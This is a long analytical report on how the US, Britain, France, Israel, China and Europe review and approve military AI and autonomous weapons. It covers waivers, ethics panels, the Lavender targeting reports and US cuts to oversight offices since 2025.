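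Approval covers only the weapon that officials reviewed. If engineers retrain an approved drone to attack trucks as well, it needs both approvals again, because its targets "substantially differ" from those in the original request. Retraining it to recognise a new camouflage pattern is a harder case, and the directive does not name anyone to decide which changes are substantial. The directive is stricter about prototypes, because taking an experimental drone to war counts as fielding it and requires approval, whatever the Pentagon calls the programme.

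### The legal review and the waiver

Lawyers review the drone separately, asking whether any treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. The Pentagon has required these reviews under its own rules since 1974, although the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires them. Weapons exempt from senior review still need a legal review.

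The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let the deputy secretary waive the requirements of the senior review "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 version drops this exception, so the deputy secretary can waive every condition that senior officials must verify, including a completed legal review. A separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. But under a waiver, no senior official has to check that the legal review is finished before soldiers receive the weapon.

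The Pentagon also made it easier to request a waiver of the review. The 2012 directive listed three officials to make the request, joined by "and", while the 2023 version lists four, joined by "or". Scharre infers that one approver can now ask for a waiver without the others' agreement. On that reading, if the vice chairman doubted a drone, the acquisition under secretary could still ask the deputy secretary to skip the review.

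| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if they attack only equipment |
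| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Changes to an approved weapon | More testing | More testing, and new approvals if the change is substantial |
| Request for a waiver | All three approvers | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | No exception in the waiver clause, though a separate duty remains |

### What is known about its use

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons its senior officials have approved, refused or exempted from review. In 2019 it said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. The first explanation seems more likely, since even the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experiments in 2023. In either case, senior officials had not refused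 any weapon in the directive's first six years.

Officials said less about the reviews after the revision. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert said the department had started using the new process but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The next month a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on any particular weapon, without explaining why. Naming a weapon under review might reveal its capabilities to an enemy, but a yearly total of approvals and refusals would reveal much less and still show whether reviewers ever refuse approval.

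Ten years after Carter signed the directive, the Pentagon was reportedly still writing a handbook for its senior reviewers (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Scharre says the old text didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. The 2023 revision fixed this by directing requests to the under secretary for policy and adding a flowchart, one branch of which ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system".

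### Principles without a signature

The directive covers few of the Pentagon's uses of AI, and the department relied mainly on principles for the rest. In 2018, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI, soon after Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board of outside advisers, who came mostly from technology companies and universities. The board consulted more than 100 experts, held public sessions and voted on its proposal in October 2019.

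In a memorandum of 21 February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last requires that people be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon weakened some of the language proposed by the Defense Innovation Board. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development and use, but Esper's version omitted "outcomes". His version also called for steps to "minimize" unintended bias, where the board had written "avoid".

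Hicks added six Responsible AI tenets in a memorandum of May 2021, intended to turn the principles into routine work:

- **Governance:** oversight structures and clear lines of accountability.
- **Warfighter trust:** training and testing that give troops justified confidence in a system.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** attention to risk from design and purchase through to use.
- **Requirements validation:** checks on ethical risk when the military decides what capabilities it needs.
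- **Responsible AI ecosystem:** cooperation with companies, universities and allies.
- **AI workforce:** recruitment and training of people who can do this work.

She made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office set up to spread AI through the department, responsible for coordination. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). That June, the CDAO took charge of a longer plan for putting the tenets into effect.

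Neither the principles nor the tenets required a programme to get the CDAO's signature. Under Directive 3000.09, the head of the CDAO monitors AI in weapons, issues guidance on testing and "advises the Secretary of Defense on such matters". The office sits on the working group but is not an approver. In November 2023 it also produced a strategy that the Department of the Air Force describes as a plan to accelerate the adoption of advanced AI. A responsible AI specialist who wanted to delay a popular system would therefore have worked for an office that was also supposed to speed the adoption of such systems.

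The principles gained some force in 2023. Before approving the drone, the three senior officials had to check that its AI would be used consistently with the principles. A programme manager could also write them into a contract, for instance by demanding records of the training data. But the software that recommended targets to a pilot needed neither this approval nor a waiver, so nobody outside the programme had to confirm that it was traceable or governable before the pilot used it.

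### National Security Memorandum 25

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. Its accompanying framework applied to the military and the intelligence agencies. The framework covered many uses of AI that Directive 3000.09 did not, but left autonomous weapons themselves largely to that directive.

The framework prohibited some uses of AI outright, including tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights and removing a human from the loop in actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It prohibited others conditionally. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw it. This rule would have covered software that gave a commander a count of the civilians near the drone's target.

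A middle category, high-impact uses, included using biometrics alone to identify people in real time for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to follow minimum risk practices for these uses, which meant assessing the expected benefits and risks, checking data quality, testing the system in realistic conditions, training operators, monitoring the system in use and giving staff a way to report unsafe uses. Agencies had 180 days to start, until 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

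Each agency needed a chief AI officer, who could waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer had to find in writing, based on a risk assessment, that the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer also had to track waivers and report them to superiors. This paperwork raised the burden of an override (C in the first section's illustration), though perhaps not by much. At the Pentagon, the chief AI officer was the head of the CDAO, the office promoting AI adoption.

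### How strong each element was

| Element | Advice | Sign-off | Stop authority | Control of waivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Working group supports the approvers | Three officials, twice | None named between approvals | Deputy secretary |
| Legal weapons review | Lawyers advise on legality | Approvers need a completed review | None | No waiver before 2023; partly open since |
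| 2020 principles and 2021 tenets | CDAO advises | None of their own | None for the CDAO | None needed |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | Chief AI officer advises the agency's leaders | Minimum practices before high-impact use | No independent official | Chief AI officer, with written reasons |

The senior review had the strongest sign-off, but an official could avoid it by persuading just the deputy secretary to waive it. Human Rights Watch has criticised this waiver as a loophole. The approvers also belong to the department that wants the weapon, and some of them run the offices that develop and buy it. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the revised directive in January 2023 and in August launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She could also waive senior review for any of those drones that needed it, and nobody independent of the programme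 could have blocked the waiver. There is no public evidence that she granted one, and she told reporters that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". The Arms Control Association makes the subtler criticism that a clearer route to approval also makes autonomous weapons easier to develop. That is probably true, but it is a weak objection to review itself. Clear evidence requirements can help developers get safe weapons approved faster and help reviewers notice when evidence is missing.

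Senior officials also have advantages as reviewers. They can weigh the danger of a faulty drone against the danger of fighting without it, and unlike an ethics adviser, they have the rank to refuse a military service's request. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman do not manage the programme. The arrangement would be more convincing if at least one approver could not be dismissed by the leaders who wanted the weapon, and if the deputy secretary had to answer the approvers' objections in writing before granting a waiver.

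Other critics think the process is too slow. Each weapon must pass two reviews on top of the usual ones, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Pentagon proposes 40 new autonomous weapons a year and substantially changes each of them twice. At two reviews each, the 40 new weapons and 80 changes would need 240 approvals a year, or about one every working day, and the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman would have to take part in all of them. A panel that worked well for an occasional missile could delay drones whose software changes every few months. The Cipher Brief reported that Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not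 designed to contemplate".

Some of the delay may come from people misunderstanding the directive. It bans no weapon and never requires a "human in the loop" or uses that phrase, but Pentagon officials often cite such a requirement anyway, according to War on the Rocks. Some early readers also took the 2012 text for a ten-year moratorium, according to *US killer robot policy*, by ICRAC, a campaign group of robotics and arms control experts. An officer who believes that autonomous weapons are forbidden will not propose one, so the review may have discouraged projects that the approvers would have accepted. Nobody can count those projects. If they existed, they would help explain why no weapon had reached the panel by 2019, and the misunderstanding would have restrained the services more than the reviewers did.

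### Mostly executive policy

Nearly all of this process was executive policy. Congress did not write the directive's exemptions, choose its approvers or adopt the five principles. One deputy secretary issued the directive and another replaced it, and the 2012 version was set to expire unless renewed. The law of war binds the armed forces regardless of Pentagon policy, and a statute establishes the position of director of operational testing, but neither gives the three senior officials their power to refuse approval for the drone.

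On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for National Security Memorandum 25 and ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda. In June 2026 he gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. By then Congress had required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and any waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the president did not need Congress's permission to order the update.

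## Military AI review in other countries

Few governments publish as much as the United States about how they approve military AI. Britain comes closest, and France publishes the opinions of an ethics committee. Outsiders know Israel's procedures mainly from the army's statements and anonymous officers. China has published principles but almost nothing about how it applies them.

### Britain's ethics panel

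The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) came out alongside a policy that set five ethical principles for military AI. They require the ministry to weigh a system's effects on people, make humans responsible for it, ensure that users understand it, guard against bias and harm, and show that it is reliable. A panel of academics, engineers, officials and campaigners helped develop the principles.

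This panel is "advisory only", according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a post by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the government body that helped to create it. Its remit covers principles, policies and frameworks, so it doesn't approve particular weapons. The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, chairs the panel, so its advice reaches a powerful official directly, but its members can only ask for a meeting. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) set out a plan for quarterly meetings. That would have meant 20 meetings from March 2021 to the end of 2025, but the panel held 11.

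The ministry at first refused to publish the panel's minutes, although its independent members repeatedly asked for openness. The campaign group Drone Wars UK obtained some of the papers under freedom of information law, according to its *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023). A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons had more success by questioning witnesses in public, although it could not order the ministry to publish. That spring it questioned a panel member, Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford University, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023). On 7 September it questioned Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, in a session recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Eight days later the ministry told the panel that it would publish the minutes, according to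 the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023).

The panel's role could be narrow. In May 2024, officials preparing a ministry-wide AI directive asked the panel how to put it into practice but said they were not seeking comments on the text, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024).

The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel did not meet between February and December 2025, while the government reorganised the ministry. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the chief scientific adviser stood in as chair at the December meeting, that the ministry had not confirmed a future chair, and that members asked to meet more often. Some of their advice would have suited a minister who wanted to adopt AI quickly. They wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI, and thought the ministry should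 present ethics as an enabler. They also wanted better ways for operators to disagree with a machine's output.

The panel has probably stopped meeting. The Ministry of Defence has published no minutes since December 2025, and Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that an AI Expert Advisory Group has replaced the panel. However, in August 2026 the ministry's web page still described the panel as active and mentioned no successor. The ministry could close the panel without Parliament's permission, as easily as Nixon abolished his science advisory committee.

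### Who approves a British project

The Ministry of Defence's approval rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that officials discussed with the panel. Every use of AI within its scope needs an ethical risk rating, and the rating determines who must approve that use.

| Ethical risk rating | Who must approve |
| --- | --- |
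| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate |

This covers far more than Directive 3000.09 does. Software that recommends targets to a pilot and a language model that helps manage staff both need a rating and an approval, even though neither is a weapon.

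The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the British Army wanted the tank-hunting drone from the first section. Its team might rate the drone without safeguards as critical because it could attack a tractor carrying farm workers. The team could then add an operator who checks each target, assume that the operator catches most mistakes, and rate the drone as moderate, which would let the Army approve its own drone. A reasonable argument for this method is that nearly every weapon would rate as critical without its safeguards, and ministers cannot examine them all. But the method lets a team assume that its safeguards work before an outsider has tested them.

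The directive gives weapons "special attention". A team must refer them to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough that the top of the department should own it, but this referral seems to depend on the same risk rating. The detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a defence research tool.

The directive goes further than the American one on stopping work. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the ministry must halt development or use until it can manage the risk. But the paragraph that requires this doesn't name anyone to order the halt, while the RAF's safety rules give that duty to named officers.

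Exceptions are also fairly easy to make. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it after assessing the added risk, and the passage on tailoring does not require an outside official's approval. Each main organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who works for that organisation and has to manage any trade-off between ethics and military need. Large projects "should" also have independent ethics assurance, but in the directive "should" means recommended and only "must" means compulsory. The covering note calls much of the text an "aiming point or ideal end state".

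British military lawyers also carry out Article 36 reviews, but the ministry does not publish their decisions.

### The Lords report and the push for speed

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The committee asked the government to define autonomous weapons, keep humans in control of them and give Parliament a proper role in overseeing them. It also asked for more openness about the ethics panel. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that panel members welcomed this at their next meeting. In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition and argued that its approach was already cautious, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

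The pressure for speed has since grown. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop software to help the army find and strike targets. That June the prime minister launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The announcement includes a promise to act responsibly but doesn't list the exemptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the taskforce must follow the AI directive.

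Another programme, the Digital Targeting Web, aims to connect sensors to weapons across the armed forces. One of its principles is that assurance, legalities, ethics and security must "accelerate tempo", according to UK Defence Journal. This is sensible if it means involving lawyers early, when mistakes are easier to correct. But if a lawyer finds that a system cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the lawyer has to slow the work down.

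British officials were also considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. A defence minister, Luke Pollard, has since told Parliament that humans must be involved in the use of weapons that select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. His answer leaves open how much human involvement is required. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argue that safeguards need to catch up with these plans, to which the new government has strengthened its commitment.

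### France's ethics committee

Florence Parly, the French armed forces minister, announced a defence ethics committee in a speech on AI in April 2019. It began work in January 2020 with 18 civilian and military members. Its chairman was a senior member of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The committee gives opinions to the minister, who may ignore them.

The French defence ethics committee's opinion on autonomous weapons, completed in April 2021, distinguishes two kinds. A fully autonomous lethal weapon could change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, and act without a human commander's assessment of the situation. The committee said France should renounce such weapons because they would break the chain of command and could not reliably follow the law of war. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if a commander limits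 their targets, area and time of operation, and stays responsible for them. It also recommended further research, partly so that France could defend itself against less scrupulous enemies.

The tank-hunting drone would probably be in the acceptable group, because a commander chooses the type of tank and the area, and the drone cannot change those instructions. The committee therefore allowed most of the kinds of weapon that commanders might want, and asked the military to give up a kind that few commanders would want.

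The ban also matched the minister's existing position. Two years earlier, in the speech that announced the committee, Parly had said that France would not let a fully autonomous machine decide who lives or dies. The opinion defined her promise more carefully, and its publication gave critics a standard by which to judge the ministry. But it does not show that the committee could restrain a minister who disagreed with it. France is also bound by Article 36, but it publishes neither its legal reviews nor any account of whether particular weapons meet the committee's conditions.

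### Israel's lawyers and the war in Gaza

Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, though officials say its military lawyers review new weapons. On paper these lawyers are quite powerful, because their head, the military advocate general, takes professional guidance from the civilian attorney general, and commanders are supposed to accept the lawyers' rulings on what the law forbids. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army must carefully verify a person's identity and role before a targeted killing, and that an independent body must investigate afterwards.

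In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system called Lavender that rated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. He relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who said they had used AI to choose targets in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army, they said, checked a few hundred of its results by hand, found about 90% correct, and then gave sweeping approval for its use against low-ranking militants. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man.

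The army denied most of this. It told the Guardian, which had published the same officers' accounts, that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law. Cole and Wilkinson also note the denial.

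The officers' accounts are detailed, and several of them agree. But the Guardian's story is weak independent confirmation because it drew on the same interviews, and nobody outside the army has examined the system. In December 2024, the New York Times added separate evidence, reporting that an order of 7 October 2023 let middle-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike on a militant. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said it had followed the law. The order supports the claim that the army relaxed its limits, but not the claim about 20-second reviews.

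The two sides may be describing the same procedure, because the army's rules can require an independent examination that officers have too little time to carry out.

| Targets a day | Time for each |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 6 minutes |
| 1,800 | 20 seconds |

The team follows the same rule and signs the same approval in every row. In two hours, an analyst can listen to phone calls and find out whether the target has given his phone to a cousin. An analyst with 20 seconds can confirm that the voice is male, but that check would miss nearly every mistake about which man it is. Commanders can cause this change just by wanting more targets without supplying more analysts, even if nobody overrides a reviewer or rewrites a rule.

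In December 2025, Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the British panel that a false recommendation does harm only if a person accepts and acts on it, according to the Ministry of Defence. He said safeguards should therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the machine. However, an officer who has only 20 seconds to decide can disregard a recommendation but has no grounds for doing so.

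Abraham's sources also said that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that the system then marked police officers and civil defence workers. If so, the 90% figure from the early sample was little guide to the later results, because it applied to only one definition.

Fast review of targets is justified only where the check can still find errors, and the Israeli army has published no error rates. The argument for speed is still serious, because militants move and a slow check may let a rocket crew fire again. Software can also warn of civilians whom a tired analyst would miss. Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli army chief, said that AI had raised the production of targets in Gaza from about 50 a year to 100 a day, which military planners would naturally count as a success.

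### China's principles and party control

China's official papers support human control of military AI in general terms. In a December 2021 position paper, China asked all countries to keep AI weapons under human control and to obey international humanitarian law. At UN talks in 2018, it proposed defining an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can learn beyond what humans expect. The tank-hunting drone would not meet this definition if its operator could recall it. China offered the definition for a treaty, so it may not reflect what the military requires of its own engineers.

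China's civilian measures on science ethics, in force since December 2023, require institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up review committees. Highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health also need a second review by outside experts. The science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, was one of the bodies that issued the measures, so the military at least endorsed them. It is unclear whether weapons laboratories have to follow them, and the military has not published a decision by any ethics committee of its own.

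In China, neither a review committee nor an engineer could take an objection to an independent court, legislature or newspaper. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the Central Military Commission and has removed several of its members since 2023. China is also bound by Article 36, but outsiders cannot check how it carries out its legal reviews.

Party control might still slow some projects. Leaders who insist on commanding every unit have reason to distrust autonomous weapons, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this restraint would last only as long as the leader wanted it. Foreign analysts can learn what officers want to buy or are debating from procurement notices and military journals, but these sources would hardly ever show that a reviewer had refused a project.

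### Why European law adds little

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed AI law in Europe, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as armies. If a manufacturer sells drone recognition software to both an army and farmers, the civilian version must comply with the act, but the army's use is exempt. According to the act's preamble, the exclusion is justified because the EU treaties leave national security to member states and international law is better suited to regulating military AI.

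The Council of Europe, the non-EU body that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU signed it on the first day. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty.

These exclusions have a practical justification, since a regulator that normally reviews hiring software would struggle to judge a missile and might never see the classified evidence. But they leave European reviewers of military AI with the law of war and human rights law. Governments mostly apply these laws to themselves before a weapon is used, and courts usually become involved only after someone has died.

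### Has an advisory body ever stopped a project?

| Reviewer | Power | Who can proceed anyway | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British ethics panel | Advice on policy | The ministry | Minutes to December 2025 |
| British approvers | Sign-off, at a level set by residual risk | Ministers | The directive, but no decisions |
| French ethics committee | Advice | The minister | Opinions |
| Israeli military lawyers | Binding on legality in principle | Nobody formally, but commanders set the pace | General statements |
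| Chinese ethics committees | Unclear for weapons | The Central Military Commission | General principles |

No published case shows the British panel or the French committee stopping a military AI project. This is limited evidence against them, because neither body was responsible for approving individual weapons, and informal early advice may have changed designs without leaving a record. The British panel also shaped the principles that project teams must now apply. But if advice had often stopped projects, at least one minister would probably have publicly taken credit for following it.

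The nearest European counterexamples involve bodies with other kinds of power. In November 2020, the Dutch defence minister stopped an army centre from gathering data on what Dutch citizens posted online, after the newspaper NRC exposed the practice. The centre analysed information and did not build weapons. The minister acted because of the press coverage and because the army had no legal basis for the work.

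Germany's parliament controlled the money for arming the Heron TP, a remotely piloted drone. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming it and said the country needed more debate about the ethics. Parliament approved the missiles in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, with the Social Democrats now leading the government.

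## Cuts to US military reviewers since 2025

American military reviewers have a stronger basis in law than the British and French ethics panels. Statutes require the Pentagon to have an inspector general, a director of operational testing, a top uniformed lawyer for each of the main services and a center for protecting civilians. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed people or cut staff in all of these offices, and it didn't need a new law to do so.

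### The inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general audits the department and investigates complaints, including those that somebody skipped a required review. The office can't halt a weapon, but it can find out whether officials followed their own rules and tell Congress. In 2020, for example, it audited the Pentagon's AI center and found that the center hadn't finished its governance framework.

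On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with those of more than a dozen other agencies. The White House emails cited "changing priorities". By law the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Storch and seven of the others sued. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because the president could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

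The office still criticized the sitting defense secretary after Storch left. In December 2025, under an acting head, it reported that Hegseth had broken Pentagon rules by sending details of imminent strikes in Yemen from his personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The Senate later confirmed Platte Moring as Storch's successor.

Hegseth has also changed how complaints work. In September 2025 he told generals and admirals that people had turned the complaints system into a weapon, and he promised an end to anonymous and repeated complaints. Officers whose promotions stall for a year over a baseless accusation have a real grievance. But a test engineer who believes that a contractor misreported a drone's results may want anonymity and is less likely to come forward without it.

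### The services' top lawyers

On 21 February 2025 Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force lost their posts. The Navy's top lawyer had already retired, and an admiral was filling in. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and would not be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. He did not publicly identify any wrong advice the replaced lawyers had given.

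Army regulations make the service's top lawyer responsible for its legal weapons reviews, so Berger's successor took over deciding whether a weapon like the tank-hunting drone is lawful. The dismissals left in place those regulations and the 2004 law that protects military lawyers' independent advice, but they changed what an officer can expect after giving advice the secretary dislikes.

It is hard to tell how far this has affected legal advice, since lawyers who keep their doubts to themselves leave no record of them. One reported case suggests that the dismissals did not silence everyone. In November 2025 NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command had doubted the legality of strikes on suspected drug boats before they began, and that higher officials, including the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers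 had raised such concerns. The dispute did not involve AI, but if NBC is right, a lawyer objected six months after the dismissals and the administration bypassed him much as Haynes bypassed the services in 2003.

In September 2025 the Pentagon also authorised up to 600 of its lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges, to reduce a backlog of millions of cases. The first group was much smaller, but each lawyer who goes is unavailable for military work for months. Freeman and Jacobs list moving resources elsewhere as one way to weaken an agency.

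### The operational test office

In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior executive. He also ended the office's support from contractors, who did much of the analysis. According to the order, an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

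The order could not change the director's legal powers. But the statute requires enough professional staff without specifying a number, so Hegseth could halve the staff and maintain that 46 was enough.

The cut came after the Pentagon had issued a manual in December 2024 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which the test office's staff had to apply. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut did not cancel a particular set of AI trials. It is more likely to leave the director's staff with less time to question the services' test plans. If the Army submitted a plan for the tank-hunting drone in which every target was a clean tank on open ground, an analyst with a week to study it might notice that it included no decoys, tractors or camouflage nets, while one with only a day might approve it. The signature on file would not show how closely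 the plan had been reviewed.

Other weaknesses in Pentagon testing have little to do with the cut. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the department's test policies and made 13 recommendations. The GAO found that the policies did not fully reflect good practice in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as the design changes. Both practices suit AI well because its software changes so often, but they also take more of the testers' time, and the central office now has less of it.

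### Civilian-harm staff and scientific boards

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths in its operations, and Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law the same year. The center studied past mistakes, and specialists at military commands were supposed to help planners avoid repeating them. Part of the plan dealt with officers' tendency to see what they expect in ambiguous evidence. This matters for AI because an officer who already expects to see a tank has another reason not to look closely at a tractor if software labels it a tank.

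In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon intended to close the center and the policy office that worked on civilian harm. The Pentagon could not abolish the center without Congress, but it could move or dismiss its staff. By 2026 former officials were telling reporters that most of the civilian-harm staff had gone. The administration has generally argued that commanders know the law of war and do not need a separate bureaucracy to remind them of it. That is a fair argument about the rules, but the center mainly produced evidence about why strikes had killed the wrong people, which commanders are badly placed to collect during a war.

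The scientific boards had less authority to lose because they only gave advice. In April 2025 the Pentagon dismissed the members of its advisory committees, saying it wanted fresh thinking. These committees included the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, the latter of which had drafted the 2020 AI principles. Early in 2026 the Pentagon merged the two boards into a single Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had also dismissed hundreds of advisory board members in 2021, soon after President Biden took office. When each new administration replaces the boards, members know roughly how long they will serve, and few members of a board that displeases the secretary are likely to be reappointed under either party.

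### The Responsible AI Division

The best evidence about reviewers who deal specifically with AI comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Senate committee asked for the review in 2024, and the audit ran from September of that year to October 2026. The audit therefore covers the last months of one administration and the first 21 months of the next.

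A 2023 memo authorised ten posts in the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to turn the Pentagon's 2020 principles and 2021 tenets for AI into routine work. One of the posts was for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of the ten. CDAO officials told the Government Accountability Office that the Pentagon had 378 AI projects that month. Three people working 250 days a year only on reviewing projects could give each one about two days a year, while ten people could give each between six and seven. In practice the division writes guidance and tools for others to apply, but the armed services also need someone to call when the guidance is unclear.

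A working council had brought the Pentagon's organisations together on responsible AI since 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations told the auditors that they ran into problems in those months that colleagues elsewhere could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own system for governing AI and had trouble finding out what others had done, according to Bot Mutiny. CDAO officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way of meetings, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

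The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 efforts. By April 2026, 29 were still incomplete, while the number and power of AI systems had grown very quickly. The 35 finished efforts were not trivial, and one of the first was to appoint people in each organisation to lead the rest.

The CDAO also lost rank in August 2025, when its head stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI* describes the move as part of an effort to unify and accelerate the department's work on AI. Before an objection from the Responsible AI Division reaches the deputy secretary, it now has to pass through an official whose main job is to develop new technology. The division itself also mixed review with another role, since officials told GAO that its tasks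 were to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring and to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers".

The CDAO appears to have been renamed since the audit. In October 2026, Soldier Systems Daily (2026) carried an announcement from a "Department of War Super Intelligence Office", which runs the targeting and data programme Maven Smart System. The office describes its job as giving troops tools "at speed and scale".

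### What ten projects can show

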